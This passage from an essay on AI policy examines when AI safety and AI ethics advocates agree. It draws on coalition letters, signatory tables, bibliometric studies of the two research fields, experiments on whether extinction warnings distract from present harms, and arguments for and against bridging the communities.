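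They answer that present problems can leave a society more vulnerable to later ones, and that uses such as surveillance and automation will become more disruptive as AI improves. They add that few people believe policy work today is pointless. They suggest four areas for cooperation: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protecting citizens from opaque systems that shape what they see and do. Advocates later converged mostly on other measures, such as audits and liability, although the watermarks that both sides wanted in 2023 fall under disinformation.

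Their historical evidence is thin. They blame a public feud between nanotechnology researchers in 2003 for a missed chance to influence policy, and credit unity for the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and for the scientists' campaign that helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. None of these examples clearly involves two groups with opposed doctrines. The missile campaign is the closest parallel to AI policy, because its members united against one weapon system, much as many groups later united against preemption.

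Stix and Maas are more convincing about what can go wrong. An agreement may be brittle, because nobody has worked out when it will stop holding. It may also be a stopgap that ends debate too early, so that both sides settle for a worse policy than they would have reached with more discussion. And if people agree only that developers should be "responsible", they get no policy and lose the chance to argue openly about principles. To avoid this, Stix and Maas advise tying agreements closely to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

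### Four explanations

None of this explains why agreements form around some AI measures and not others. There are at least four possible reasons.

**One measure can serve several purposes.** If this explains the agreement, people should agree most easily on measures that work the same way whatever danger they fear, and should start to disagree when someone has to specify the danger. Legal protection for outside testers fits well, since it applies whatever flaw a tester is looking for. So does the dispute over the EU's Code of Practice, which began when the drafters chose which risks developers must test for. The campaign against preemption also fits, because a state can use its power to legislate against any harm. The explanation works less well for SB 1047, which an economic justice group and the actors' union supported although it dealt only with catastrophes.

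**Both communities lack information that companies hold.** This should make it easier for them to agree on access, disclosure and incident reports than on penalties or limits. Their letters to Congress contain the same complaint. A letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation in September 2026 told senators that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". A letter published by Demand Progress in November 2025 warned that preemption could leave state regulators knowing too little about AI systems to enforce even ordinary laws against discrimination. But a lack of information does not explain why liability was the most widely shared demand of 2023 and 2024. Advocates also disagree about the solution, since confidential reports to officials satisfy only some of the people who want disclosure.

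**Both groups face the same opponents.** If this explains their agreement, coalitions should be largest when industry backs a bill that threatens every member, and should shrink when legislators offer some members a better deal. The fight over preemption followed this pattern. About 250 organisations opposed adding it to the defence bill, and when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan narrowed their federal bill, Public Knowledge went from opposing it to praising it. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination fits less well. Technology companies fought it much as they had fought SB 1047, but it is unclear whether any safety organisation defended it. A common opponent does not seem to be enough to unite the two groups when one has little at stake.

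**People postpone the details.** If this explains the agreement, loosely worded texts should attract wide support and lose it as drafters fill them in. Signatories to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, for example, endorse only its spirit. Incident reporting appealed to both communities as an idea in 2024, but California, New York and Illinois then defined an incident in a way that excludes most harms the ethics community studies. Some detailed proposals have kept support from both communities, however. The 2025 paper on reporting flaws in AI models, written by people from both, went as far as proposing a standard form.

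That paper helps to separate the first explanation from the last. Its authors could agree on the details because the details did not depend on which flaw a tester might find. An agreement is likely to survive drafting if the measure works the same way whatever the danger, as a reporting form does. It is at risk if the main thing left to decide is which dangers to cover, as it was with the EU's list of systemic risks. Shared opponents explain the size and timing of coalitions better than they explain what the members want.

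### Who signed the letters and the declaration

Signatures are a more exact, though limited, record of who has agreed to what. The table covers the November 2025 and June 2026 letters against preemption, the September 2026 letter on binding standards, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

| Organisation | November 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Yes | Yes | No | Not listed |
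| Data & Society | Yes | Yes | No | Not listed |
| DAIR | Yes | No | No | Not listed |
| Encode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the twenty organisations that signed in September, eleven had signed the November letter, eight had signed the June letter and at least nine had endorsed the declaration. If a group and its lobbying arm count as one, six organisations supported all four texts: the Alliance for Secure AI, Common Cause, Design It For Us, the Economic Security Project, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project. Only the Alliance is an AI safety organisation, and none of the six is a research institute from the ethics community. Most of the six belong to neither community and campaign on subjects such as consumer protection and corporate power.

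AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society did not sign the September letter, which included a sentence on existential risk. That sentence may explain why AI Now and Data & Society did not sign, since both had signed the June letter, which did not mention extinction. DAIR had not signed the June letter either, so it may have had a reason other than the wording for not signing both times.

Most other organisations that signed in June were also missing in September. Only eight of more than 130 signed both letters, or about 6%. If AI Now and Data & Society had each been as likely to sign as any other June signatory, the chance that neither would have signed is:

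(1 − 0.06)² ≈ 0.88

We would therefore expect them to be absent even if they had no objection to the wording, perhaps because the organisers approached few groups. The calculation assumes the two decisions were independent, which they may not have been, but a more careful calculation would hardly make the two absences strong evidence of an objection.

Other missing signatures are also easy to misread. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode campaigned against the Great American AI Act, yet neither signed the June 2026 letter opposing it, which Demand Progress Action and others signed. The Future of Life Institute signed neither letter against preemption but asked in September for states to keep their powers. A missing signature shows only that an organisation did not sign, so nobody can cite the September letter as a statement of the ethics community's views. Showing that doctrine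 was the obstacle would require a public refusal from the same institutes, or their willingness to sign a version without the sentence on existential risk.

### Two research fields that rarely meet

Research papers provide better evidence that doctrine remains divided. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these 6,442 papers, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

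They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within the field. The overall figure can be higher than both because each collaboration across the divide counts once in the total but lowers the figure for both fields. The percentages fit a network in which, out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross the divide:

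- all collaborations: (47 + 36) ÷ 100 = 83%
- safety researchers: 47 ÷ (47 + 17) ≈ 73%
- ethics researchers: 36 ÷ (36 + 17) ≈ 68%

Only about half of these researchers' collaborations would have stayed within one field if they had chosen partners without regard to field, so the separation is real. But 51% of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so the separation is less stark than the 83% figure alone suggests.

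Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields is fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration seems to come from a few prolific authors holding the whole network together, as happens in many sciences, rather than from the divide itself. The study also leaves out preprints, where safety researchers publish much of their work, and people can influence each other without writing a paper together.

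Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead examined the content of papers, using 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They used the scores to sort the 3,536 papers with an available full text into four modes.

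| Mode | What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Does not seriously discuss the other field | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Puts the other field's concerns beside its own without examining its positions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Maps disagreements and looks for shared problems | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Rejects the other field's account of the problem | 32 |

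Papers can ignore the other field without being hostile to it. A paper on a technical flaw in a learning algorithm may have no reason to discuss racial bias, and one on welfare software may have no reason to discuss superintelligence. Confrontation was rare in both fields, appearing in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. The smaller counts are approximate. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved partly because they changed some of their own scores after reading the model's explanations.

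A second language model classified the stances that the 163 papers outside the disengaged majority took on the risks and remedies they discussed. It classed 71% of these stances as endorsement, 26% as qualified acceptance and 1.4% as rejection. In both fields, about three quarters of the papers dealt with what evaluations can prove. Researchers in both have found that tests often fail to measure what their designers claim. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider a joint account of this problem the largest opportunity for cooperation.

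Researchers found much less common ground on public oversight. It came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the two fields, but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that did. This is surprising, because ethics organisations campaign constantly for oversight. It suggests that campaigners and lawyers have done more than academic researchers to build agreement on it.

The two fields' remedies can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic speech made language models more biased against marginalised groups. A developer who added a filter to pass a toxicity test could then fail a bias test. An auditor might have to decide which result matters more, but campaigners can ask for "evaluations" in general without making that decision.

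### Whether warnings of extinction distract the public

Experiments can partly test one doctrinal dispute, over whether concern about a future AI catastrophe reduces concern about AI's present risks. Critics of doomsday talk assume that it does. In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, notes that they want to push the subject of catastrophe aside or into the distant future.

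Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how great their impact would be.

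People who read headlines about existential risk rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but their concern about immediate harm did not consistently fall. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, the headlines about existential risk lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant.

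This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a frightening headline makes people forget about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, uses the study to argue that claims of distraction are generally false. It adds that one of the researchers described existential risk as "sci-fi doom", so any bias on her part probably ran against the result. But the experiments do not test the version that matters most to legislators and funders. A committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between two dangers, even if its members would rate both nine out of ten in a survey. A single set of headlines also cannot show what years of news coverage would do.

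The public's priorities also give the safety community a practical reason to cooperate. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, later endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which covers chatbots and work as well as superintelligence. This could be seen as using the other community's issues to recruit for one's own, but that matters less if the resulting measures help the people whose problems attracted the support.

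### Common ground between two forecasts

Some people have looked for agreement by writing down where they disagree. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in April 2025, describes how AI might automate its own development within a few years, with human extinction as one possible ending. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, forecasts gradual change. In November 2025, members of the two teams published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* about what they had in common.

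The two teams disagreed mainly about when, if ever, AI would become able to do almost everything people can. Before that point, both expected AI to behave like a normal technology, though one at least as important as the internet. Both thought "normal" would no longer apply if very general and capable systems arrived soon. Much of their apparent clash of worldviews was therefore a disagreement about a forecast, which events could help to settle.

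The teams also agreed on policy. They thought nobody had yet solved the problem of making AI reliably do what its users intend, and they did not want AI systems to control critical infrastructure or make important decisions on their own. They supported transparency, auditing and reporting, and wanted governments to get better at tracking the industry. They thought it would be dangerous for a company to automate AI research in secret. All these measures help show which forecast is right, so people who disagree about the future have an extra reason to support them, whether they expect slow progress and want public evidence of it or expect an explosion and want the earliest possible warning.

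The article is less useful as a model for the wider dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor had signed the AI Now Institute's 2023 brief, but they don't speak for DAIR or the unions, and the two teams were not divided over discrimination. Events can show that a forecast was wrong, but they won't settle whether a regulator with one vacancy should hire an expert on pathogens or on housing discrimination. Kokotajlo did sign the September 2026 letter as an individual.

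### The case against bridging

Some critics think AI safety and AI ethics advocates should not look for common ground. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence grows out of a set of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. On this view, the people who warn about superintelligence and many of those trying to build it share a worldview that gives too little weight to people alive today. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test. If advocates from both groups campaigned together for evaluations of artificial general intelligence, they might concede that somebody should build it.

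Sunstein's theory does not fully answer them. He thinks people show mutual respect by leaving one another's deepest commitments alone, but he makes an exception for some that are "invidious or palpably confused". Someone who believes that longtermism descends from eugenics could say that the exception applies. A better reply is that people can support a measure without respecting a co-signatory's philosophy. Gebru was a lead author of the 2023 brief on general-purpose AI, and neither she nor the safety researchers who signed it had to give up their views. The objection has more force when the measure itself reflects the ideology, as it might if officials had to weigh the interests of people in the far future against those of present workers.

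Many in the ethics community also fear that joint statements lend credibility to companies' claims about their own products. Hoes and Gilardi's results give this some support, since the existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe. A letter that combines a useful measure with a warning of extinction may therefore help advertise the technology it is meant to restrain. Advocates can reduce this risk by leaving the warning out, as the organisers of the November 2025 letter did. Safety advocates would reply that if the danger is real, hiding it would mislead legislators about why they need the measure. Each side could honestly give its own reasons in a separate letter supporting the same measure.

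Safety advocates have their own reason for caution, because a coalition that adds a demand for every member may end up with a bill too broad to pass, or with a regulator whose few experts must cover everything from nuclear weapons to hiring software. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint that ethics researchers' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too general for an engineer to implement. That complaint is unfair to much of the field, which has produced exact tests for bias, but the worry about resources is reasonable. Adding fundamental rights to the EU's Code of Practice did not remove any of the four risks that companies must always assess, so a wider list need not weaken the original one, though it does give the same officials more to check.

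An alliance between the two communities could also leave out people whom both neglect. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy parties in the global North for treating existential risk as the greatest danger, but argues that the usual focus on immediate harms doesn't adequately describe the global South's situation either. The three letters to Congress concerned American law, and people in Kenya could not vote for the legislators who received them. A shared measure such as incident reporting could help people there only if companies also had to report harm outside the United States.

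Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation on shared problems but accept that confrontation is sometimes more useful. It can expose whose evidence is taken seriously and how money influences research, while polite coexistence may let one group cite the other's concerns to deflect criticism without changing anything. In the protest over the EU's draft Code, for example, the signatories publicly attacked a text that Yoshua Bengio and other experts had helped to write, and the final version required companies to consider risks to fundamental rights. If the signatories had kept quiet to preserve unity, the drafters would have had less reason to change the text.
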